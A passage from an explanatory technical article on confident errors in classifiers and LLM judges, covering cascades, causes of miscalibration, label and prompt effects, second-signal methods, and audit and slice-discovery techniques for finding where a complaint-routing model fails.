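| Cascade | 210 | 342 |

In the second case, the stronger model repeats 150 of the 250 withheld errors and gets 12 complaints wrong that the sorter had right. Although its overall accuracy is the same in both cases, the cascade is better than either model when their errors are independent, and worse than the stronger model alone when they overlap. In general, the change in accuracy compared with using only the stronger model is

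(share of cases accepted where only the first model is right) − (share of cases accepted where only the stronger model is right).

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek usually repeated Jev's most confident errors when rating essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of ratings and collected the three models' verdicts on the same cases. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies did so in 95% of their verdicts.

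This left little room for escalation to improve accuracy. Even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the threshold using the test answers, cascades from Jev to the inexpensive models were at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single model. With the more expensive models as the second stage, the largest gain over the best single model in either price group was 1.7 points. But in the main comparison, a cascade matched the best language model on seven of nine test sets for less than half the cost.

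The results also held for a second typed decision model, Perplexity's Decider, although its cascades gained little for a different reason. On six of the nine sets, the Decider alone was already the most accurate judge or tied for most accurate.

The overlap was smaller in the cascade that Li and colleagues tested. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that Jev got wrong. Both models got the other 15 wrong, which is still about three times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Many JudgeBench questions have answers that a reasoning model can work out, so the second stage has an advantage there. Essay ratings depend more on the raters' standards, and if the written criteria leave those out, a stronger model may not be able to infer them either. Some of the apparent errors may also reflect disagreement among the raters.

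Using a second model from another company may not solve the problem. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a study of more than 350 language models in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that an accepted prediction is right, so a second model can't replace the random audit by people.

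The company can measure the overlap before it builds a cascade by running both models on the same labelled cases and counting how many withheld errors the second model corrects and how many right answers it replaces with wrong ones. It should also compare the result with a cheaper cascade that uses an ordinary language model as its first stage. Tang and Zheng found that only one of the five studies where this comparison applied had made it. On an outside benchmark for agents, the cascade that started with Jev cost more than the ordinary one and was no more accurate.

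## Why models make errors with high confidence

Some confident errors are normal. A well-calibrated model is wrong on 2 in 100 of the predictions it scores at 0.98. The complaint sorter accepts 9,000 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.98, so its 180 confident errors match the number expected from its scores.

High-confidence errors are a problem when there are more of them than the confidence scores imply, and a total can hide this excess. Suppose the mean confidence is 0.98 for both English and Spanish complaints. The scores then imply 164 errors among the 8,200 accepted English complaints and 16 among the 800 accepted Spanish ones, or 180 in total. The actual numbers are 108 and 72, which also add up to 180, but the Spanish complaints have 56 more errors than the scores imply and the English ones have 56 fewer.

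Other models make more errors overall than their confidence implies. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes. Its mean confidence on 1,000 images held out from training was 0.981, which implies 19 errors, but it made 76.

### Training that goes on raising confidence

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing the negative log-likelihood. For a single training example, this loss is 0.105 if the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9, 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss on an example long after the model labels it correctly. Once the model labels nearly the whole training set correctly, scaling up all the logits reduces the loss further. This also raises the model's confidence in its wrong predictions on new cases.

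The 2017 paper *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* describes training a 110-layer network on photographs in 100 classes. When the experimenters lowered the learning rate partway through training, the error rate and the loss on test images both dropped sharply. The loss then rose again, while the error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The extra training made the predicted labels more accurate but the probabilities worse, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have kept training.

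In the same experiments, calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks. Strengthening the penalty on large weights kept improving calibration well after accuracy had peaked. The paper does not claim that these differences cause miscalibration, but they are consistent with the explanation, since larger networks fit their training data more easily and the penalty limits how large the logits can grow.

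Networks trained in the same way still show the effect. Gogulapati's network finished training with a loss of 0.0068, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.993 for the true class, but it classified only 92.9% of the test images correctly.

This kind of overconfidence raises scores generally but may leave their order largely intact. Among Gogulapati's 10,000 test images, the 5,000 most confident predictions included only 8 of the 708 errors. Temperature scaling, or a threshold chosen from labelled cases, can therefore correct much of the problem. A model that gives high scores to one kind of wrong prediction is harder to correct.

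### Inputs far from the training data

A network can become more confident as an input moves further from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

As long as the same units stay on, the whole network is a linear function, and the logit for class k has the form

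fₖ(x) = vₖ · x + aₖ.

When some units switch on or off, the weights vₖ and the constants aₖ change. The possible inputs therefore divide into regions, each with its own linear function, and the number of regions is finite. Now multiply the input x by a growing number α. The input moves outward in a straight line, and because the regions are finite in number and convex, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on,

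fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ,

so the gap between the top logit and any other grows in proportion to α. The softmax turns a growing gap into a confidence that approaches 1.

Suppose vₖ · x is 0.3 for one of two classes and 0.1 for the other, and both constants are 0. The confidence is 0.55 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because at T = 2 the confidence reaches the same values when α is twice as large. A threshold doesn't help either, because these inputs end up with the highest scores.

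The theorem holds for almost every input, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the outer regions. In practice, pixel values have a fixed range, so nobody can scale an image without limit. Transformers fall outside the theorem because their attention layers are not piecewise linear. The danger is clearer for a model whose inputs are unbounded numbers. If a fraud detector receives a payment in cents instead of dollars, the amount is 100 times too large, and the model may give a wrong answer with nearly 100% confidence. A range check on the input would catch that mistake before the model runs.

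Hein and colleagues also tested a remedy on image classifiers. They added noise images to the training data, searched near each one for the version that gave the highest confidence, and trained the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for that version. Confidence fell on noise and on unrelated kinds of images, while the error rate on the original task stayed similar. This remedy requires retraining, so it can change individual predictions.

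### Patterns that stop holding

A model can also be confidently wrong about ordinary inputs if it relies on a pattern that held in training but doesn't hold in use. For example, a model that reads X-rays may rely on signs of treatment instead of signs of the disease. Training reinforces any feature that correlates with the label, and the confidence score reflects how strongly that feature is present, even if it no longer predicts the label.

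Li and Hoiem, in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, measured the result by leaving some kinds of cases out of training. For example, they trained a gender classifier on faces of people aged 18 to 59 and tested it on younger and older people as well:

| Task | Unfamiliar cases | Error rate, familiar and unfamiliar | ECE, familiar and unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Under 18 or over 59 | 2.8% and 14.7% | 0.013 and 0.109 |
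| Cat or dog | Other breeds | 1.6% and 9.5% | 0.010 and 0.078 |
| Mammal, bird, fish, or reptile or amphibian | Other kinds of animal | 10.4% and 29.1% | 0.048 and 0.187 |

In a calibrated model, the error rate among predictions with a score of at least 0.99 should be below 1%. For the gender classifier, this rate was 12 times as high for the unfamiliar ages as for the familiar ones, while the overall error rate was only about five times as high.

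Temperature scaling fitted on familiar ages removed 73% of the gender classifier's calibration error on those ages but only 20% on unfamiliar ones. A calibrated ensemble of ten networks removed 29% on the unfamiliar ages. The experiment is evidence that unfamiliar cases lead to excess confidence. It doesn't show that one misleading cue was responsible, because it didn't identify which features stopped being predictive.

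Class frequencies can also differ between training and test data. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, studied models that sort retinal scans into four classes. In the training data, 47% of the scans were normal and 8% showed drusen, deposits under the retina. In the test data, each class made up 25%. One model recognized only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong predictions on them were as stable under small changes to the image as its other predictions.

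A score can be too high when class frequencies change after training. Suppose a model trained on these data gives a scan a 0.95 probability of being normal and 0.05 of showing drusen. The odds for normal are 19 to 1, partly because normal scans were more common in training. If the two classes were equally common, the odds would be 19 × 0.080/0.472, or about 3.2 to 1, and the probability of normal would be 0.76. A system that withholds predictions scoring below 0.9 would therefore accept this one when it should have withheld it.

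To confirm the cause, Kalita and Singh removed 98% of the training images for two classes of ordinary photographs and left the test set balanced. The model then recognized only 9% of the test images in those classes, down from 77%, but its predictions on them were nearly as stable as before. Correcting the retinal models' probabilities for the true class frequencies raised the share of drusen scans they recognized from 14% to 53% on average. This correction changes labels, but as with vector scaling, a designer can keep the original label and use its corrected probability as the score.

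### Missing classes and wrong labels

If an input's correct class is missing from the label set, any prediction the model makes for it is wrong. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 complaints concern data privacy, which no department handles, and the sorter accepts half of them with a mean confidence of 0.98. That confidence implies about 2 errors among the 100 accepted complaints, but all 100 are misrouted. Calibration on the existing departments can't correct this, because the labelled cases include no privacy complaints.

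The softmax score can help detect inputs from classes a model wasn't trained on, but it often doesn't do so well enough. Kalita and Singh trained 14 networks on ten classes of photographs and tested them on images from a collection with different classes. The score separated known from unknown classes with an AUROC of 0.85.

Consistently wrong training labels can teach a model to make confident errors. If staff filed every complaint about gift cards under billing when it belonged to another department, the loss on those examples falls only as the model becomes more confident in "billing". Random mistakes distort confidence less, because when 95% of similar complaints are labelled "billing", the model fits the data best by giving that label a probability near 0.95. If the same staff also labelled the test cases, the model's errors count as correct answers, and it looks accurate and well calibrated.

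The evidence that wrong training labels cause confident errors is mostly indirect. Large networks can fit nearly all their training examples, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* notes, and the loss is computed the same way for wrong labels as for correct ones. But these facts don't show how many confident errors in real systems come from wrong labels.

Wrong test labels make right answers look like confident errors. Yang and colleagues set aside 93 questions before testing Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option the caller supplies. On each of these questions, a reasoning model, Qwen3.8-27B, had agreed with the benchmark's label in at most 5 of 10 attempts. Jev disagreed with the label on 76 of them, and on 68 of those it chose the same alternative as most of Qwen's answers.

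Jev made 40 errors on the remaining 738 questions, so including the disputed ones would have nearly tripled its error count. The two models may be right about many of these labels, but they could also share a mistake. A person should therefore check the label before counting a confident disagreement as the model's error.

### Errors that begin before the model judges

A model can judge its input correctly and still be wrong because the input is wrong. Yang and colleagues tested this with logs in which several users joined and left projects. Jev had to identify which projects one user belonged to after the last entry. When that user's membership had changed 16 times, Jev answered 53% to 80% of the questions correctly, depending on the length of the log.

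Jev's confidence score was useful for finding these errors, separating right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83. As the number of changes rose, the probability it gave the right option began to fall before Jev made any mistakes.

The experimenters then added a one-line summary of the user's projects that left out the last change. The log still contained that change, but when the outdated answer was an option, Jev chose it 61% to 100% of the time, depending on the number of changes and the length of the log. For these inherited errors, the AUROC was 0.53, close to chance. With two changes in the log, it was 0.26, so Jev was usually more confident when it followed the outdated summary than when it didn't.

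A likely reason is that the score reflects how strongly the text supports an option, and a plain statement can give strong support even when it is out of date. The complaint sorter would have the same problem if it received an old order summary that listed a parcel as lost. The customer might be writing about a refund after the parcel arrived, but the summary would still strongly support the delivery option.

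Training a model to hand off questions didn't solve the problem. In three open models similar to Jev, the training raised the share of errors that the models handed off from at most 14% to between 30% and 40%. For errors caused by an outdated summary, the share rose from 0% to between 3% and 9%.

Checking the summary separately worked better. On logs of up to 8,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B rejected 95% of the outdated summaries when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 70% for Jev. An ordinary program could also hold any case whose summary is older than the latest log entry.

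The names of the options can also cause errors. Each option has a short label, such as "billing", and a definition that states when it applies. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, tested what happens when the two conflict. They swapped the labels between classes but kept each definition with the class it described, then measured accuracy by the definitions. The results for four open models on 833 classification questions were:

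| Model | Accuracy, ordinary and swapped labels | AUROC of confidence, ordinary and swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| LAYA-TD | 84.9% and 13.6% | 0.81 and 0.24 |
| LAYA-EN | 86.7% and 12.4% | 0.82 and 0.19 |
| LAYA-ML | 79.2% and 21.8% | 0.73 and 0.29 |
| VON | 85.1% and 85.1% | 0.81 and 0.81 |

With swapped labels, LAYA-TD usually gave its wrong answers higher confidence than its right ones, as it would if it simply followed the labels. With two options, the swap would then reverse which answers were right. Accuracy would fall from 85% to 15% and the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.19, close to the observed values. A confidence threshold would accept mostly wrong answers and send the few right ones for review.

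Swapping the labels didn't affect VON because its software gives the model only the definitions, while LAYA's puts the label in front of each definition. When Azizi and colleagues removed the labels from LAYA's input, swapping them no longer had any effect. When they added the labels to VON's input, its accuracy with swapped labels fell to 22.8%. Neither change altered the models' weights, so this is strong evidence that the labels in the input caused the difference between these two models. Azizi and colleagues didn't test Jev itself, whose internal workings are secret.

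Even sensible label names can lower accuracy. In a test on 3,500 artificial support tickets, the rule for escalating a ticket appeared only in the label definitions. LAYA-TD got 74.2% right when the options were "escalate" and "hold", and 89.3% when they were "A" and "B". On the ordinary classification questions, however, replacing the names with letters lowered its accuracy from 84.9% to 79.7%, because the names contained useful information.

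A developer can check whether the labels are affecting the answer by asking the same question twice, with different labels but the same definitions, and seeing whether the probabilities differ. On the support tickets, 19% of answers changed between the two versions, and withholding them left an accuracy of 89.2% on the rest.

A model can also answer wrongly because of how a question is worded. Putting "Is it false that" in front of yes-or-no questions reversed the correct answers but barely changed LAYA-TD's probabilities, so its accuracy fell from 64.2% to 35.8%. VON's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 26.3%. A developer can avoid this problem by asking "Is this request authorized?" instead of "Is it false that this request is authorized?"

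### Adding a second signal

Asking twice with different labels catches errors that the score misses, so other signals might do the same. Three studies from 2026 tested this for image classifiers and got different results:

| Study | Second signal | Test images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANARY | Distance from training images of the predicted class, ignoring the main directions of variation | Shifted | Matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 conditions |
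| ShiftGuard | Distance from the center of the predicted class, in all directions | Ordinary | Made error detection worse |
| Perturbation consistency | How well the prediction survives small changes to the image | Ordinary and shifted | Worse than confidence on ordinary images; helped under noise |

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) explains why a single score can miss errors. Just before its last layer, a network represents an image as a list of numbers called features, 768 of them in the main model studied. A small change δ in the features changes the softmax score by about g · δ, where g is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Any small change at right angles to g leaves the score almost the same, and 767 of the 768 independent directions are at right angles to g. Two images can therefore have the same score even if one is very unusual for its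 predicted class.

Most distances between features nevertheless add little, because they largely measure how well the classes are separated, which the softmax score already reflects. CANARY, the method that Shin and Kim propose, tries to keep only what the score lacks:

1. It finds the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and removes them.
2. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the new image to its 100th-nearest neighbor among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
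3. It converts this distance and the softmax score to percentiles, called r and m here, by comparison with correctly classified validation images. Higher values are more reassuring.
4. It combines them as w ln m + (1 − w) ln r, with a weight w chosen on labelled validation images.

If w is 0.8, an image with m = 0.6 and r = 0.02 scores −1.19, and an image with m = 0.4 and r = 0.5 scores −0.87. The second image ranks higher despite its lower softmax score because the first looks very unusual for its predicted class.

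The 385 conditions paired each of five networks with each of 77 image sets, including corrupted photographs, artistic renderings and natural photographs that are hard to classify. CANARY was never worse than the softmax score by more than chance could explain, but its gains were small. The average AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.841 for the network whose softmax score performed worst, and by less than 0.001 for the main model.

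ShiftGuard tested a simpler distance, measured from the average features of the predicted class, by combining it with the softmax score and the entropy in a logistic regression. Adding the distance lowered the AUROC from 0.9235 to 0.8814 and raised the number of errors among the 5,000 predictions ranked safest from 8 to 34. At 90% coverage, the error counts with and without the distance were almost equal (282 and 286 errors), so the distance mainly worsened the ranking of the most confident predictions.

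Several differences between the studies could explain the opposite results. Gogulapati measured distance in all directions, including those that Shin and Kim found redundant. The logistic regression was fitted to predict errors rather than rank them, using 1,000 images with only 76 errors. In CANARY, the weight on the softmax score was chosen to maximize the AUROC and was between 0.70 and 0.95, which limits the harm a useless distance can do.

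The type of network and the test images probably mattered too. Shin and Kim found that CANARY's distance was almost useless on its own (AUROC 0.55 to 0.57) for two convolutional networks trained on small photographs. Gogulapati's network was of the same general type. ShiftGuard was tested in a single training run and only on ordinary images, so its results don't show whether the distance would help under distribution shift. Nobody has tested which of these differences accounts for the result.

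Kalita and Singh tested a signal based on consistency rather than distance. They rotated each image by 2 degrees, changed its brightness and contrast, added noise, blurred it and compressed it, then measured how often the predicted label stayed the same and how much the confidence changed. On ordinary images, the combined consistency score detected errors less well than the softmax score in every family of models. For 16 networks in which only the final layer was trained for the task, its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the softmax score, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

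The logit margin explains why. For a label to change, the runner-up's logit must catch up with the top one. If the changes in all the logits form a vector Δ, this can happen only when

margin ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖.

If the logits are 4, 2 and 1, the margin between the top two is 2. The logits must then move a Euclidean distance of at least 1.41 before the prediction can change, for example if the top one falls by 1 and the runner-up rises by 1. The original prediction already gives the margin, so consistency can add information only if the logits move more for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same margin. On ordinary images they hardly did, and the size of the movement separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance.

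On images with added noise, the networks' mean confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points, and the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. The most useful check was to blur the image. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise. On images that were already blurred, however, the consistency score was worse than the margin. Over all 19 kinds of corruption, it was slightly worse than the softmax score.

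A system could try to learn when to use consistency by combining it with confidence. The gain under noise then depended on which labelled images Kalita and Singh used to fit the combination:

| Images used to fit the combination | Change in AUROC under noise |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| Ordinary images only | +0.009 |
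| Other corruptions, but no noise | +0.002 |

Consistency therefore helped substantially only when the system had already seen and labelled a similar shift. CANARY's main advantage is that it needed no labelled examples of the shift, but its gains were much smaller than the largest ones here.

Averaging the predicted probabilities over slightly altered copies of an image worked better than checking whether the predictions for those copies agreed. For 14 networks trained entirely on small photographs, the averaged confidence had an AUROC of 0.939 on ordinary images, compared with 0.920 for the usual softmax score and 0.904 for agreement. A designer can use the average only as a confidence score and keep the network's original label.

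A company that wants to add a second signal should count accepted errors with and without the signal at the coverage it plans to use, because ShiftGuard's loss was large at 50% coverage and close to zero at 90%. The comparison should include examples of the shifts the company expects. Even a good second signal will miss some errors. Shin and Kim note that CANARY can't detect an input that looks typical of the wrong class. If a complaint about a lost refund reads exactly like one about a lost parcel, its features will be close to those of real delivery complaints, and only information from outside the model can reveal the error.

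## Finding the inputs a model misunderstands

Checking a model's predictions can show which kinds of complaint it often gets wrong, as well as its overall error rate. A company can start with groups of complaints it can name in advance, such as those about one product or in one language, and then search for groups nobody has thought of.

### Where the low scores cluster

The company can begin without new labels by grouping the complaints by each recorded feature and comparing the share withheld in each group. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 complaints concern a product launched last month, and the system withholds 100 of them. That is 25%, compared with 9.4% of the other complaints, so complaints about this product are unusually hard for the model to classify. The reviewers have already labelled the withheld complaints, so the company can also see which departments the model confuses.

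Checking only low-scoring predictions misses any errors the model makes with high confidence. The other 300 complaints about the new product passed the threshold with a mean confidence of 0.97, so this check would not reveal any errors among them.

### Auditing accepted cases by region

In fact, the model gets 120 of those 300 wrong, which is two thirds of all its accepted errors:

| Accepted complaints | Number | Mean confidence | Errors the scores imply | Actual errors | Accuracy |
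|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product | 300 | 0.97 | 9 | 120 | 60% |
| All others | 8,700 | 0.9803 | 171 | 60 | 99.3% |
| Total | 9,000 | 0.98 | 180 | 180 | 98% |

The company doesn't know these numbers, because nobody has checked the accepted complaints, but its staff can label a random audit sample of them. An audit of 300 would typically contain 6 errors, which is the number that a mean confidence of 0.98 implies, so the total doesn't suggest a problem.

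The problem appears when the staff sort the audited complaints by product. About 10 will concern the new product, and about 4 of those will be wrong, although their scores imply only 0.3 errors. If each prediction really had a 3% chance of being wrong, the probability of 4 or more errors in 10 would be

Σₖ₌₄¹⁰ C(10, k) · 0.03ᵏ · 0.97¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00015,

or about 0.015%. Four errors are therefore strong evidence, provided that the company had decided in advance to look at the new product separately.

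A random audit can still miss the region. An audit of 300 complaints has about a 9% chance of including at most one of the region's errors, and a region one-fifth as large would contribute only about two complaints. The company should therefore audit a fixed number of complaints from each region it has reason to suspect, and weight each region's results by its share of all complaints. Suppose it finds 12 errors in 30 complaints about the new product and 2 errors in 270 other complaints. The raw error rate is 14 out of 300, or 4.7%, but the weighted rate is about 2%.

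Comparing accuracy with mean confidence is more informative than accuracy alone, because a region with many errors may already have suitably low scores. The comparison can also show that a model is underconfident. After Kalita and Singh trained the last layer of one network for only 50 steps, its accuracy was 79% but its mean confidence was 26%. Its predictions were as stable under small changes to the image as those of a fully trained network, so only the gap between accuracy and confidence revealed the fault.

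Regions can overlap, and the first one that looks suspicious may not best describe the problem. The accepted Spanish complaints had 72 errors where their scores implied 16. Suppose half of the 300 complaints about the new product are in Spanish, and the model gets 40% of them wrong in either language. Then 60 of the 72 Spanish errors concern the new product. The other 650 Spanish complaints have 12 errors, very close to what their scores imply. Collecting more Spanish complaints about older products would therefore help little.

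### Why a region found by searching needs a fresh sample

The figure of 0.015% doesn't apply if the company found the region by looking through the errors. If it checks 500 combinations of product, language, month and other features, the chance that at least one looks this bad by luck could be about 7%. Starting from the errors is even riskier. Several of any six errors will probably share a feature, such as a mention of a discount code, and a region drawn around them will have a high error rate because it was chosen to include them.

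The solution is to write down a description of the region, draw new accepted complaints that match it, leaving out the ones that suggested it, and count the errors. Among 30 new complaints about the new product, the company should expect 0.9 errors if the scores are right and 12 if the model's accuracy is 60%. If it treats the problem as confirmed when the model gets at least 5 wrong, it has about a 0.2% chance of confirming a false suspicion and about the same chance of missing a problem this large.

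### Paying people to beat the model

Random audits are inefficient when the serious errors are rare. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost give the example of a classifier that looks for hate speech, which appears on fewer than one in 1,000 web pages. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of each class, a person checking random pages would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the classifier had missed.

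Attenberg and colleagues paid people to find pages that the classifier would get wrong. The payment rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents. In an early version, people mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had labeled hateful, because these were easier to find. They then made finding hateful pages a separate task.

In the final version, 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error in the hate-speech classifier. When people instead checked a sample spread evenly over the range of scores, they found errors in 9% of cases. For an adult-content classifier, the figures were over 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors people found by trying to beat the classifiers were pages the model had called harmless with 100% confidence. The errors seemed to form coherent groups, which suggests that the models had missed whole kinds of page. *Adversarial Test Set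 for Image Classification* describes a later public contest that used the same approach to find photographs that image classifiers mislabel.

This kind of search can reveal problems that nobody anticipated, but it can't measure how common they are. People submit pages they expect to fool the model, so a 27% error rate among submissions is not an estimate of the error rate in ordinary use. After they find a kind of error, the company still needs a random sample of matching cases to estimate how often it occurs.

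### Algorithms that choose which cases to check

A company may already have thousands of accepted predictions and enough money to check only a few hundred. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, proposed an algorithm for this situation. ("Unknown unknowns" is a common name for confident errors.) It first groups predictions that have similar features and similar confidence scores, and gives each group a short description. It then treats the groups like slot machines with unknown payouts, which statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem. After checking one case from each group, it chooses the next group by the highest value of

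uᵢ + √(2 ln N / nᵢ),

where uᵢ is the average reward from group i, nᵢ is the number of cases checked there and N is the total number checked. The second term favors groups that the algorithm knows little about.

Suppose each error earns a reward of 1. People have checked 10 cases in group A and found 4 errors, and checked 2 in group B and found none. The values are 1.10 for A and 1.58 for B, so the algorithm chooses the next case from B. If people have still found no errors in B after checking 10 cases, the values become 1.17 for A and 0.77 for B, and the algorithm returns to A. The full method also subtracts the cost of checking, and it gives less weight to a group's old results as its unchecked cases run out.

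Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on a cat-and-dog classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of cats that weren't black. The classifier mistook white dogs for cats. The algorithm often chose groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and rarely chose white cats, because the classifier usually got those right. The method relies on errors being concentrated in groups that the available features can distinguish. If the complaint data don't show which product a customer bought, the algorithm can do no better than a blind search at finding the new-product errors.

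An algorithm that earns the same reward for every error tends to keep returning to the first rich group it finds. When Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, looked at the first five errors that the best bandit strategy found in the cat and dog pictures, most were tabby cats near a cage. They proposed rewarding a set of errors for how well it covers the rest of the data:

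U = Σₓ cₓ · max sim(x, q), with the maximum taken over the errors q found so far.

Here cₓ is the model's confidence on case x, and sim is the similarity between two cases. An error adds more the less it resembles those already found, and a near-duplicate adds almost nothing. The algorithm repeatedly chooses the case with the largest expected gain and updates its estimate of each group's error rate as the answers come in. For a company that wants to know all the ways its model fails, maximizing this gain is a better goal than finding as many errors as possible.

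### Looking for more errors than the scores predict

In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette object that both methods can succeed without learning anything. These studies counted any error with a confidence score above 0.65 as a success. A perfectly calibrated model gets 35% of its predictions wrong at that score, so an algorithm can find plenty of errors by checking cases slightly above the threshold. On all four datasets they tried, checking the least confident cases first beat Bansal and Weld's algorithm on that algorithm's own coverage measure.

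They propose judging a search by the standardized discovery ratio:

SDR = (errors found) / Σ (1 − confidence), summed over the checked cases.

The ratio's denominator is the number of errors that the scores imply. If the company checks 50 complaints with scores of 0.90 and finds 5 errors, that is as many as the scores imply, so the ratio is 1. The audit of 300 complaints also has a ratio of 1. For the 10 audited complaints about the new product, 4 errors were found and the scores imply 0.3, so the ratio is about 13.

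Maurer and Bennette's algorithm gives a reward of ln(1/(1 − c)) for finding an error with confidence c, so the reward is twice as large at 0.99 as at 0.90. It then subtracts a penalty for leaving cases far from any known error. On the cat and dog pictures, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage method and 1.6 times that of the bandit. On two sets of text about films, all the methods did about equally well, because the models were most overconfident just above the threshold, where even a simple search finds the errors.

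In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) measured how much they had to alter an image before the classifier changed its label. They then checked the images that needed much less alteration than others with the same confidence. On the cat and dog pictures, this method found four times as many errors as the confidence scores implied after 20 checks, and more than twice as many after 50. On two of the three datasets, the older methods found about as many errors as the scores implied. The classifiers had already undergone temperature scaling, so general overconfidence is unlikely to explain the new method's success.

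Bennette and colleagues point out that even a ratio well above 1 doesn't prove that a model is overconfident, because the search didn't choose its cases at random. The company should treat a high ratio as a reason to suspect overconfidence, then test for it on a fresh sample.

### Discovering regions automatically

Some algorithms go further and propose whole regions, which researchers often call slices. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a method with three steps:

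1. A model trained on both images and text converts each labelled case into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for cases with similar meaning.
2. A clustering algorithm groups cases that have similar embeddings and the same kind of error.
3. The method averages the embeddings in each group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and finds the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

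For the clustering, the method assigns each case a likelihood in each region of

P(region) · P(embedding | region) · [P(true label | region) · P(predicted label | region)]^γ.

A larger γ puts more emphasis on the errors and less on similar content. In the complaint example, the algorithm might find a group of similar complaints that are mostly about product faults but that the model usually classifies as "delivery". The subtraction in the third step removes what all product-fault complaints have in common, so that the description can show what is different about this group.

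To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings with known weak regions, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some of the regions were rare in training, some were exceptions to a misleading pattern, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found the region in 36% of the settings, while no earlier method found it in more than 23%. For photographs, Domino ranked the right name for the region first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of region.

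A company that runs Domino and finds nothing therefore has little reason to feel safe, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn about a false sense of security. They found that for misleading patterns in photographs, grouping cases by their true and predicted labels worked better than Domino's clustering. This grouping takes minutes, so it is worth trying first.

The algorithm also needs enough labelled errors to form a group. An audit of 300 accepted complaints contains only about 6 errors. The 1,000 withheld complaints contain 250 errors that reviewers have already corrected, and these could suggest regions to check among the accepted complaints. However, few of these errors would come from a region where the model is nearly always confident.

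More recent methods change how regions are formed or described. LADDER, as *CASPER* (2026) explains, compares the average embeddings of right and wrong predictions within each class and retrieves sentences that describe the difference. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) uses the reports and records that accompany medical images to look for attributes whose presence greatly raises the error rate within a class. *GH-ESD* (2025) proposes explanations for object-detection errors and then tests them statistically, which partly addresses the problem of chance findings.

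Success rates depend heavily on what counts as finding a region. A common measure takes the ten cases an algorithm ranks highest in a group and counts how many belong to the known region. An algorithm could get a perfect score by ranking ten new-product complaints first, even if it missed the other 290. *CB-SLICE* (2026) also measures how much of the known region the group contains. *GH-ESD* adds that most existing benchmarks cover whole-image classification and simplified misleading patterns, so a high score may not mean success on messier problems.

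### Can people use the regions?

After an algorithm groups a model's errors, a person still has to work out what the errors in a group have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people get this right. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or broccoli. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of errors. The students described the kind of photograph they thought the model failed on, and the researchers tested each description on a sample of matching photographs. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on that sample was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general.

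| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Average number of the 20 photographs that fit the description |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Domino's advantage over random errors is unlikely to be due to chance, but PlaneSpot's could be. The percentages exclude 44 of the 180 descriptions because the researchers found too few photographs that matched them.

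Descriptions of groups that looked coherent were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fit the student's description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms select errors within a group and leave out similar photographs that the model got right. For example, 20 misrouted complaints could all mention a discount code even though 2,000 others with a code went to the right department.

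People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and their descriptions all agreed for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups and all differed for 30%. The company should therefore ask several people to describe a group independently and test each description. Some students wanted to look up other matching photographs while they worked, and a tool that allowed this could help people reject a wrong description early.

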